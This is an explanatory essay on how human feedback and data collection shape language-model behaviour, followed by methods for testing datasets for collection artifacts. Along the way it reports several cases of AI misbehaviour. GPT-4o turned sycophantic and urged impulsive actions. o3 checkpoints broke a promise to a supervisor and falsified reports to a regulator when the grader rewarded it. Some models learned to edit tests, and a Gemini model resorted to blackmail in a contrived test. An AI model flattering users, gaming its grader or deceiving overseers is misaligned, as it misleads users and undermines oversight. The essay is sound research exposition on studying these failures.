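On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

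OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also notes that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

Changing the weights on the reward signals can reverse the direction of training. In an invented example, the primary signal scores agreement with a false belief 0.5 below a correction, and user feedback scores it 0.8 above. With weights of 70% and 30%, agreement scores 0.11 lower overall, and training at β = 10 reduces its frequency from 30% to 12%. With equal weights, agreement scores 0.15 higher, and the same training raises its frequency from 30% to 66%.

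The people who click these buttons also wrote the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that these users reward sycophancy more than independent raters would, because a user who holds a false belief will tend to take agreement with it as correct.

OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good, and people seemed to like the new model in a trial with a small share of users. But such trials measure much the same immediate approval as the new reward signal, so this one had the same weakness as a held-out test set from the same data collection. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, and none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company launched the update based on the user data and later called that the wrong decision. In its first statement on the rollback, it said that it had "focused too much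 on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI's account fits the theory well, but it is an early assessment of an update that combined several changes, including to memory and to the freshness of the data. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a model retrained without the new signal, so the contribution of user feedback to the problem is unknown.

### Overused words

Amplification may also explain why ChatGPT overuses some words. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) reports that the frequency of "delves" in biomedical abstracts rose from 0.21 per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. The study identified 21 such words, including "intricate" and "underscores", that had surged without an obvious cause and that ChatGPT used more than human writers did.

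The journalist Alex Hern suggested in 2024 that the words might come from the English used by raters in countries such as Nigeria. Juzek and Ward checked a collection of texts from many varieties of English and found no variety in which the words were especially common. This result doesn't support the idea, but it doesn't rule it out either, because most of the national samples contain only about a million words, which is small for counting rare words.

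A later paper, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), looked for the effect of human feedback itself. The researchers had Llama 3.2 continue the same abstracts before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Afterward, the model used "nuanced" about 84 times as often and "underscore" about 29 times as often. That training uses both preferences and example answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

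They therefore ran a preference test. Llama wrote many abstracts from the same notes, and the researchers chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version contained many more of the words that training had boosted. They recruited 400 people in countries of the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa, to resemble the workforce that AI companies often hire. They excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. The rest made 4,039 choices and picked the version with more of the boosted words 52.4% of the time.

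Juzek and Ward report this preference as highly significant, but their main test treats all the choices as independent even though each person made about 19. Their second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, and its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That puts 52.4% only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, a gap that chance could easily produce.

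Even a real 52.4% preference would multiply the odds by only 2.6 at β = 10, far less than the increase for "nuanced". Abstracts that contained "nuanced" lost slightly more often than they won, perhaps because participants had come to associate the word with AI. The test did not measure preferences for "delve", because the researchers had removed abstracts with the best-known AI words. In the 2024 study, 201 participants in India showed no significant preference overall, but tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence.

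The later study can't show whether raters' country matters either, because it had no comparison group from elsewhere. Juzek and Ward leave open whether raters' age, location, dialect or task would explain such a preference. Hurried raters anywhere might take a scholarly-sounding word as a sign of quality.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI traced another verbal habit to a particular reward. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company was not alarmed at first, but the increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

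Most mentions of "goblin" came from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which added instructions to be playful and enthusiastic. This personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so the word was nearly 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere. The instructions explain part of this, and people who choose such a personality may also ask about more fantastical things.

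To look for a cause in training, OpenAI compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Comparing outputs for the same task removes differences in what people asked. The result is therefore close to the condition in the covariance theorem, under which a behaviour grows if it is over-represented among high-reward responses to the same prompt. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the creature outputs scored.

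The company also does not say that human raters caused the faulty reward, or how the reward scores were calculated. The case is therefore evidence about how training amplifies and spreads a habit, but not about whether the habit began in human feedback.

Mentions of the creatures rose in training samples with the Nerdy instructions, and by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions, where they had not been rewarded. The formula for the best policy treats each prompt separately, so a reward that applies only under the Nerdy instructions should leave response probabilities for every other prompt unchanged from the base model. But a real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so a change made for one can alter its behaviour on the others.

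OpenAI describes a second way the effect can grow. Developers often train models on text that earlier models wrote. If a reward makes creature words more common and some of those outputs become example answers for later training, the next model starts out using those words more often. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in such data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

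The multiplication compounds if each round of training starts from the policy the previous round produced. In the earlier example, weak training at β = 1 raises agreement from 30% to 39%. A second round would raise it to 49% and a third to 59%, the same as a single round at β = 3. The KL penalty would not prevent this, because it would measure each round's distance from the previous round's policy rather than from the original one.

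OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The model never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions in Codex, its coding agent. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes the operators of Chatbot Arena, who saw mentions of the creatures in their own traffic, where no such instruction applied.

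### How far a habit spreads

The goblin case led Zhao and colleagues to study when a habit appears only under the instructions a model learned it with. They trained two small models on examples of four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and praising the user before solving a problem. Each training run used one of 15 system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, which made 120 trained models. They then tested each model under the other system prompts.

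Habits spread most widely when the training prompt put the model in a state close to its default one, as measured by its internal activations before training. Distance from the default correlated with how confined a habit stayed to its training prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. When Qwen learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% under others.

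The habit stayed mostly confined to a "Playful Mentor" prompt, which resembles the Nerdy instructions. Its rate was 61.9 percentage points higher there than under the other prompts. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, since ChatGPT also still mentioned goblins far more often in the Nerdy setting. However, the experiments used example answers rather than rewards, and OpenAI's models had been through many more stages of training.

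Zhao and colleagues found that a behaviour taught under a specific system prompt spread more widely if the model had first been taught a different behaviour without any system prompt. They could also confine a habit to its training prompt by adding the original model's own responses to prompts without instructions to the training data. With this addition, Qwen mentioned goblins in 62.7% of responses under the training prompt and 4.0% under the others.

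## Whether the result is a learned value

The mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models were a habit of style, and few people would say the models valued goblins. Agreeing with users, refusing certain requests and admitting mistakes are harder to classify. Each is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and training on human feedback can strengthen any of them.

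### A working test

It is reasonable to call a disposition a value if it meets three conditions:

- It appears in situations unlike those in training.
- It guides the model's choices even when that costs something else, such as a finished task or the user's approval.
- It survives a change in who is judging.

A model might learn in programming tasks to report when its code fails. If it also reports gaps in a legal search, the disposition has extended to a new situation. If it reports a failure when a false report would have earned a better score, the disposition guides its choices even against its incentives. If it still does so for a judge who rewards finished work and never checks, the disposition has survived a change of judge. A model can pass this test to a greater or lesser degree. The test concerns only behaviour, so it leaves open whether the model feels or cares about anything.

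Models usually don't sacrifice other goals to keep a habit of style, which counts against calling the habit a learned value. A policy that favours long answers may write them on unfamiliar subjects and for new readers, yet still write one sentence when a user asks for one. Mentions of goblins did spread to new situations, appearing in responses to prompts without the Nerdy instructions, but OpenAI reported no case in which a model gave up a correct answer to mention a goblin.

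The change of judge needs some care because some values concern other people's wishes. A model that values serving its user should write differently for a different user, as long as it still aims to serve them. Similarly, a model that sought approval from whoever was grading it could pass the whole test, and would then have a value that nobody intended. The test also doesn't show where a disposition came from, so one that began as a collection artifact can still be a value.

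### Why feedback leaves the goal open

Suppose raters compare answers to spreadsheet questions and check the formulas, so they prefer responses that correct a user's faulty formula. At least three goals would lead a model to give such responses: helping the user, pleasing these raters, and scoring well with the grader, the process that assigns the reward. The table shows what a model with each goal would do about a faulty formula.

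| Situation | Help the user | Please these raters | Score well with the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, where the raters check the formula | correct it | correct it | correct it |
| The same raters grade, but would miss the error and like reassurance | correct it | reassure | reassure |
| A program grades, and checks only that the formula runs | correct it | correct it | leave it if it runs |
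| Nobody grades the answer | correct it | correct it | no prediction |

Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several explanations equally well. Collecting more comparisons like those in the top row does not help tell them apart. For an ideal learner, each comparison multiplies the odds between two goals by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the recorded choice. If both goals give it the same probability, that ratio is 1, and even 100,000 comparisons leave the odds unchanged. Ten comparisons on which the goals disagree can be decisive. If one goal gives each recorded choice a probability of 90% and the other 10%, the odds shift by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Gradient descent is not an ideal learner and may memorise the ten exceptions, but it needs such comparisons to learn the distinction.

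Developers can collect examples where helping the user differs from pleasing the original raters, for instance by hiring experts who notice errors the raters missed. No such examples can train a model out of trying to score well with the grader, because training reinforces whatever the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this disposition reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They point out that a policy that correctly predicts the grader's preferences gets a high reward, so training can't penalise it.

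According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that fit training equally well, and it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers can make the intended goal fit training better, for example through inoculation prompting, in which they change the training instructions to allow the behaviour the grader rewards.

### Wrong goals in a game and in pictures of faces

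The best-known demonstration that confounded training can produce the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent could run straight past it while still avoiding obstacles, so its skill carried over to the new levels without the intended goal.

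*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) later compared more than 100 ways of training such agents on one or more tasks in sequence. It tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments and identified salient features as one driver of the results. An agent's whole training history may therefore matter, not just the last task it learned.

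HappyFaces, a benchmark for image classifiers, contains a simpler form of the same ambiguity. Each picture has a face above a word. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces appear with "HAPPY" and sad faces with "SAD", so a classifier could learn to use either the expression or the word. The unlabelled pictures combine expressions and words differently. The challenge is to notice that two rules fit the labels and to learn both. Its creators meant the benchmark as a toy model of monitoring, in which a deployed system detects that features it had treated as one no longer occur together.

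A person could solve HappyFaces by cropping each picture to the face, but its creators consider this cheating because it relies on knowing which features matter. Preference data can't be fixed as easily, because the qualities that make a response helpful and those that make it appeal to raters aren't in separate parts of the text.

Both demonstrations differ greatly from current language models. The CoinRun agent learned from a single game, with no earlier knowledge of what coins are for, and a HappyFaces classifier assigns labels but does not pursue goals. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want before it is trained with rewards, which could make the intended goal easier to learn. That text also covers tests, graders and rewards, so the model can represent goals involving them, which the CoinRun agent could not.

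### When the grader and the developer disagree

To find out which goal a language model follows, researchers have to make the goals conflict. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained the model on them as if they were ordinary text. In one set, the grader favours a certain way of writing code and OpenAI's leadership favours the opposite. In another set, the preferences are the other way round. They trained one copy of the model on each set and compared the copies:

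gap = rate of the feature when the grader favours it − rate when the leadership favours it.

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. The documents have to include both preferences, because in early trials with only one, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. A change in their code could then have been an attempt to serve the user.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so none of the checkpoints was the o3 that customers used. The tests covered neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's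 leadership or a fictional EU law. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of these three against each other. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

The researchers then studied honesty instead of quotation marks. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with about 300 attempts per cell.

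| What the grader rewards, according to the documents | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's promise-keeping depended heavily on the judge, so it did not count as a value under the test. In the bottom row, where honesty earned the reward, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one, so a test that visibly graded honesty would have misleadingly ranked it as the more honest model. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, also produced a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

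To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measurements mostly identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly. The method is therefore more trustworthy for comparing versions of one model than for deciding whom a single model favours. They also compared original models with versions that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on programming tasks. For one feature of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15.

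The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. For a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The effect did not replicate. Højmark and colleagues had warned that such a result would be hard to interpret, because the method took a lot of adjustment and may fail on a new model even if the model seeks reward. Still, the failure is a reason not to assume that every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker.

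Some evidence from newer models doesn't depend on fictional documents. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. This second result shows that the representation influenced what the model did, although a model can be aware of a grader without wanting to please it.

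### Why varied training may help and harm

The usual remedy for the CoinRun error is to put the coin in many different places during training, so that running right stops working. But this variety may favour a more general shortcut, which is to work out what the grader will reward. Suppose developers divide 1,000 training updates equally among ten kinds of task. At most 100 updates can reinforce a trick that works on only one kind, but all 1,000 could reinforce working out what the grader will reward.

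A theoretical study, *Physics of RL*, points in this direction. It uses a mathematical toy model in which reward-seeking reasoning starts out rare and competes with behaviours that earn reward without reasoning about it. Reward-seeking reasoning can dominate even from a very low starting probability if the training is varied enough, and the rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They intend the measurements as a shared way to test arguments about why traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

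A trait can also spread without itself being rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. In a simulated policy small enough to calculate exactly, the equation closely tracked the rise and fall of traits that were merely correlated with quality. A trait that no response displayed could not spread, which is consistent with the covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues.

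Developers could test the idea about task variety on a large model by training some copies on few kinds of task and others on many, with the same amount of computing for each, and comparing how strongly each copy favors its grader.

### Training on different groups of raters

A model may learn to please the grader, or absorb the outlook of a particular group of raters, instead of learning the intended goal. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the group matters. The study recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five responses to prompts about gender and rated them for toxicity, emotional awareness and other qualities. Men rated responses as less toxic than women did. Conservative participants rated them as more emotionally aware than liberal participants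 did, and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than White participants did.

Ali and colleagues then trained separate copies of seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the difference between copies trained on White and Black raters' ratings was about as large. Copies trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Because the copies started from the same models, the ratings must have caused these differences.

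Another language model, GPT-4o mini, assigned the scores, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Conservative participants might have judged the emotional awareness of the model trained on their feedback differently, so a lower score does not mean that a model served its own raters worse. People of the same sex, ethnicity or political leaning also agreed only modestly with one another.

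How the researchers combined the ratings had a larger effect than the sex of the raters. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, compared with 16 for training on only the majority rating for each response. Keeping every rating also supplies more training examples, but that can't fully explain the difference, because averaging the ratings for each response reduced toxicity by 23 points. A developer who records who the raters were but not how their disagreements were resolved would miss an important part of the collection process.

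These models had learned something from their raters, but there is little evidence that it was a value. Training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness, and training on liberal or White raters' views of emotional awareness did not significantly change toxicity. Ali and colleagues see this as a sign that such training has no unintended side effects. It also means that the models had not broadly adopted a group's outlook. The study did not test whether the dispositions would persist when acting on them meant giving something up, or whether they would hold under a different judge.

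### Values inherited from pretraining

Value leanings may also predate the human feedback. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, two reward models scored one-word answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The one built on Google's Gemma ranked versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama ranked versions of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data, so the feedback can't explain the difference.

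Across ten reward models and 27 prompts of this kind, the models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than the models built on Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed on another 27 prompts that were framed negatively, for example by asking for the worst thing ever. The underlying Llama and Gemma language models already differed in this way before they were trained to follow instructions.

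Human feedback weakened the contrast. When the researchers trained their own reward models on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed during the first third of training, but never closed. With about 100,000 comparisons from another dataset, Llama and Gemma ended up much closer. A reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both after as many comparisons. Preference data can therefore shift a leaning that began in pretraining, but it may take far more data than many developers have.

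Pretraining is a serious alternative to any explanation that starts with the raters. A leaning that comes from pretraining may still be a collection artifact, because people also choose the pretraining texts, but hiring different raters would not address its cause. Ranking single words is also a weak test of values, because scoring "Freedom" above "Love" involved no trade-off for the reward models.

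Ali and colleagues varied the raters while holding the starting model fixed, and the reward-model researchers did the reverse. Combining the designs would show how much the raters and the starting model each contribute. Developers could train Llama and Gemma separately on ratings from each of two groups, then test the four resulting models on choices between conflicting values.

### Principles, AI feedback and checkable rewards

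Raters' habits may matter less now than they did for InstructGPT, because developers now write down principles for their models, have other models judge responses against them, and reward answers that a program can check. Anyone can read a written principle and argue for changing it, which is much harder to do with the unspoken habits of 40 contractors. A proof checker also doesn't score an answer higher for flattery or bulleted lists.

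But each of these methods also depends on how people set it up. Ali and colleagues object that fixed principles bypass human disagreement and risk imposing a narrow set of values. A language model that applies the principles also has its own preferences, such as the preference for sycophancy that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in AI judges.

Models can also pass on behaviour through the example answers they write. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini trained only on example answers. The model was sometimes confused about the date, and it resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. Engels and Nanda traced both behaviours mainly to the "teacher" model that had written the answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the behaviour, while deleting the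 prompts from the training data did not. The answers reflected who wrote them, as did the hypotheses that crowd workers wrote for SNLI.

Checkable rewards replace raters with a program, which removes the influence of the raters' tastes but misses whatever the program doesn't check. The models that Redwood Research trained had learned to edit the tests, and o3's reward-seeking grew during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities.

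### Tracing a value to its source

None of these studies traces a named moral or political value in a deployed model to a feature of data collection. Ali and colleagues measured the effect of changing the raters, but they studied models they had trained themselves and qualities such as toxicity. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* traces a difference in values to the pretrained models but doesn't identify the texts responsible. It also notes that Fulay and colleagues (2024) observed political bias in reward models without settling where it came from. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o rollback concerns a deployed model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of user feedback.

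Murray and colleagues came closest to a complete chain of evidence from training data to behaviour. They linked Tülu 3's rejection of true claims about inventions to about 250 training examples, and weakened the behaviour by changing the data. That behaviour is a factual error, but the method would also work for a value. Researchers could pick a political leaning that a model shows even when the user will disapprove, and identify a feature of the data collection that might explain it, such as the raters' country or their instructions. They could then retrain the model with only that feature changed. For most commercial models, only the developer has the data to do this.

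## Testing a dataset for collection artifacts

Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data usually requires a developer's access, but anyone with a dataset can check it for artifacts before training on it. Some tests need only the examples and their labels. Others compare annotators, sites or dates, which is possible only if the collectors recorded who produced each example and under what conditions.

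### What to record during collection

| Record for each example or comparison | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Annotator or rater, under a pseudonym | Testing a model on people absent from its training data |
| Recruitment wave | Comparing early recruits with later ones |
| Version of the instructions, including sample answers | Finding patterns that began with a change of wording |
| Source of each text, image or response | Checking whether the camera, website or language model predicts the label |
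| Date, time and order of presentation | Detecting drift over a session or a preference for whatever comes first |
| Pay, time limits and workload | Checking whether hurried people choose differently |

Published preference data usually falls short of this. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, researchers can typically see the prompts, the responses and the choice, and often a timestamp. Rater identifiers are less reliably available, and workload, breaks and earlier tasks are usually missing. Some tests also need items that the collectors must plan in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some items across sessions, rewording others and randomising the order of presentation to test whether a rater's choices are stable. The most widely used preference datasets lack such repeats.

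Commercial developers often disclose even less. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers publish about their methods, found no figure for the amount of preference data behind Google's Gemini and no information on whether Google had filtered it. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers' reports often give only some of their reasons, or none, for which annotators they hired, what they asked them and how they combined conflicting judgments. For the Community Alignment dataset, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues published the exact instructions, the range of hourly pay ($28 to $90, depending on education and country) and the number of comparisons per annotator (median 67).

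### Models that see only part of each example

The partial-input baseline is the oldest of these tests, and it needs only labelled examples that divide into parts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe it in four steps:

1. Choose the part to keep, such as the hypothesis or the question.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
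3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training examples.
4. Test it on the reduced test examples.

If a model trained on only part of each input scores well above what it would get by always choosing the most frequent label, that part contains a clue to the label, as SNLI's hypotheses did. A low score is much less informative. Feng and colleagues showed this with a dataset in which the premise is one code word, the hypothesis is another, and the label depends on the combination. A model given only the hypothesis would score poorly, even though a model given both could learn the labels by memorizing the pairs.

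| Premise | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis D | Hypothesis F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so a model that sees only one of the two code words can't do better than guessing. A model that sees both can memorise the nine combinations and label every example correctly without learning anything about how sentences relate. The dataset therefore passes the premise-only and hypothesis-only tests, even though a model can solve it using only the artifact.

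Feng and colleagues then looked for clues of this kind in SNLI. A BERT model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The model changed its answer from entailment to contradiction, which is correct because the boy in the premise is smiling at the camera.

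The paper calls this an artifact because the extra word looks useless to a person. That label may be too strict, since people do tend to smile for cameras, so part of the clue exists outside the dataset. But the model is still guessing from a typical scene instead of comparing the two sentences, and a hypothesis-only test would miss this.

Designers can run similar checks while writing questions. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, did so for a test of 2,366 questions about pictures, Polish culture and the Polish language. They gave language models the picture and the answer options but not the question. If the models answered correctly more than about 60% of the time, annotators reviewed the item and could write more plausible wrong options or turn it into an open question. They also gave models the questions without the pictures, and rewrote or removed any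 questions the models could still answer.

These checks skip the training step, so they can't reveal a pattern that a model would learn from seeing many of the dataset's questions.

### Training on the test set

Many tests for models that handle images or video come without a training set, which leaves a partial-input baseline nothing to train on. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose using the test questions themselves. Their Test-set Stress-Test is a form of cross-validation:

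1. Split the questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a language model on the questions, options and correct answers of four parts, without the images.
3. Have it answer the fifth part, and record the probability it gives to each right option. For questions with a numerical answer, record how close it comes.
4. Repeat until each part has served once as the held-out part.

The number recorded for each question is its bias score, and the test's score is the average over all questions. The model's score before this training reflects what it already knew, so subtracting it isolates the effect of patterns learned from the other questions. The table gives the results for Qwen2-7B, a language model that can't process images.

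| Test | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (distances, sizes and positions in videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, position and depth in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (questions chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

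The two large gains are on tests whose designers generated questions from templates. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, while a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 that include one. An ordinary test without images can miss such patterns. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5) as on MMStar, but training raised its score on the VSI-Bench questions by 13.6 points.

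MMMU shows the opposite pattern. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. If that success came from regularities in how the questions and options were written, a model trained on four-fifths of them with their answers should have learned some of those regularities and done better on the rest. Qwen2-7B's accuracy hardly changed after this training, so GPT-4o probably relied on knowledge from pretraining. Some knowledge of chemistry, for example, is often enough to answer a chemistry question without the diagram. Brown and colleagues also compared three sizes of another model and found that larger versions did better on MMMU without images but not on VSI-Bench, which fits this explanation.

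The inference isn't conclusive. When Brown and colleagues counted right answers instead of averaging probabilities, Qwen2-7B did gain 5.4 points on MMMU, and a stronger model might have learned more. GPT-4o's prior knowledge could also include the test items themselves, if its training data contained them, and the stress test can't distinguish recall of those items from knowledge of the subject.

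It also can't detect an artifact in the images it leaves out, which is the main limitation of partial-input baselines. Random splitting can exaggerate the gain because several VSI-Bench questions may be about the same room, and the answer to one can help with another. Keeping each room's questions on the same side of the split lowered the gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so this overlap explains little of it.

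### Repairing VSI-Bench

Designers can use high bias scores to identify questions to consider rewriting or removing. For their repaired version of VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues instead wrote separate rules for each type of question. These rules removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions because their answers were easy to guess from statistics, such as questions about the size of an object that was close to the average size for its kind.

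The researchers measured the effect with LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model they had trained on 10,000 questions generated from the same templates but about other rooms.

| | Original VSI-Bench | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Score with vision | 57.1 | 48.7 |
| Score without images | 44.7 | 32.0 |
| Difference | 12.4 | 16.7 |

The score without images fell by 12.7 points and the score with vision by 8.4, so more of the remaining performance depends on the video. Some fall in the score without images was expected because the rules targeted guessable questions, which makes random removal a useful comparison. Removing the same share of questions at random left the gap between the two scores at 12.4 points. An automatic procedure that repeatedly removed the questions with the highest bias scores, then recalculated those scores, widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

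The repair is incomplete. Training LLaVA-Video on the 10,000 similar questions still raised its score without images by 11.7 points on the repaired version. Brown and colleagues did not rerun the stress test after the repair, although removing questions can create new patterns in the answers. The rules also changed the mix of questions, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones.

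### Testing one word at a time

A partial-input model can reveal that a clue exists without identifying it. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, introduced a test that produces a list of suspicious words. It needs only the examples and their labels. For each word and label, it calculates

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) / n).

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information about the label. In a balanced dataset with three labels, p₀ is one-third. The result is the number of standard errors between the observed and expected shares.

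Suppose a word occurs in 1,000 examples and 40% of them are contradictions. The difference from one-third is 0.0667 and the standard error is 0.0149, so z is about 4.5. If the word occurs in only 100 examples, the same 40% gives a z of about 1.4, which chance could easily produce.

A score of 4.5 would be very strong evidence of a link for a word chosen in advance. But SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, and when researchers test that many, a few can score high by luck. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided their accepted error rate of 1% by the number of words, a method called the Bonferroni correction. This puts the cut-off at nearly 5, so the word with 1,000 occurrences falls just below it. The word would need about 1,230 occurrences at the same 40% to reach the cut-off.

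Gururangan and colleagues' earlier ranking by mutual information placed words that were distributed very unevenly across labels highest, such as "nobody". The z test also finds common words that appear only slightly more often with one label. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest z values for neutral hypotheses, and "there" has the highest for entailments. Both "there" and "to" appear in the sample answers that SNLI's workers saw for the corresponding labels.

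Gardner and colleagues tested whether such words influence a model by giving single words to one trained on SNLI. The probability it assigned to a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly linked with that label than for the 50 least linked. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in whole sentences may differ.

Their mathematics also explains why collecting more data the same way doesn't remove an artifact. Suppose a collector discards one in five negative film reviews that contain "amazing" and keeps everything else. If the word would otherwise be evenly split between positive and negative reviews, 1/(2 − 0.2), or 55.6%, of the reviews containing it will be positive. That share stays the same however many reviews the collector gathers, while z rises from about 1.1 for 100 occurrences to about 11 for 10,000.

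A small dataset can pass the test because it has too few examples to expose the bias. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer suspicious words in a random 24% of SNLI's training data, although the same annotators had written it. In a very large dataset, the test flags words for tiny differences. A word that occurs 100,000 times would be flagged if 34.1% of its occurrences had a given label instead of 33.3%, so designers need to look at the size of the difference as well as z.

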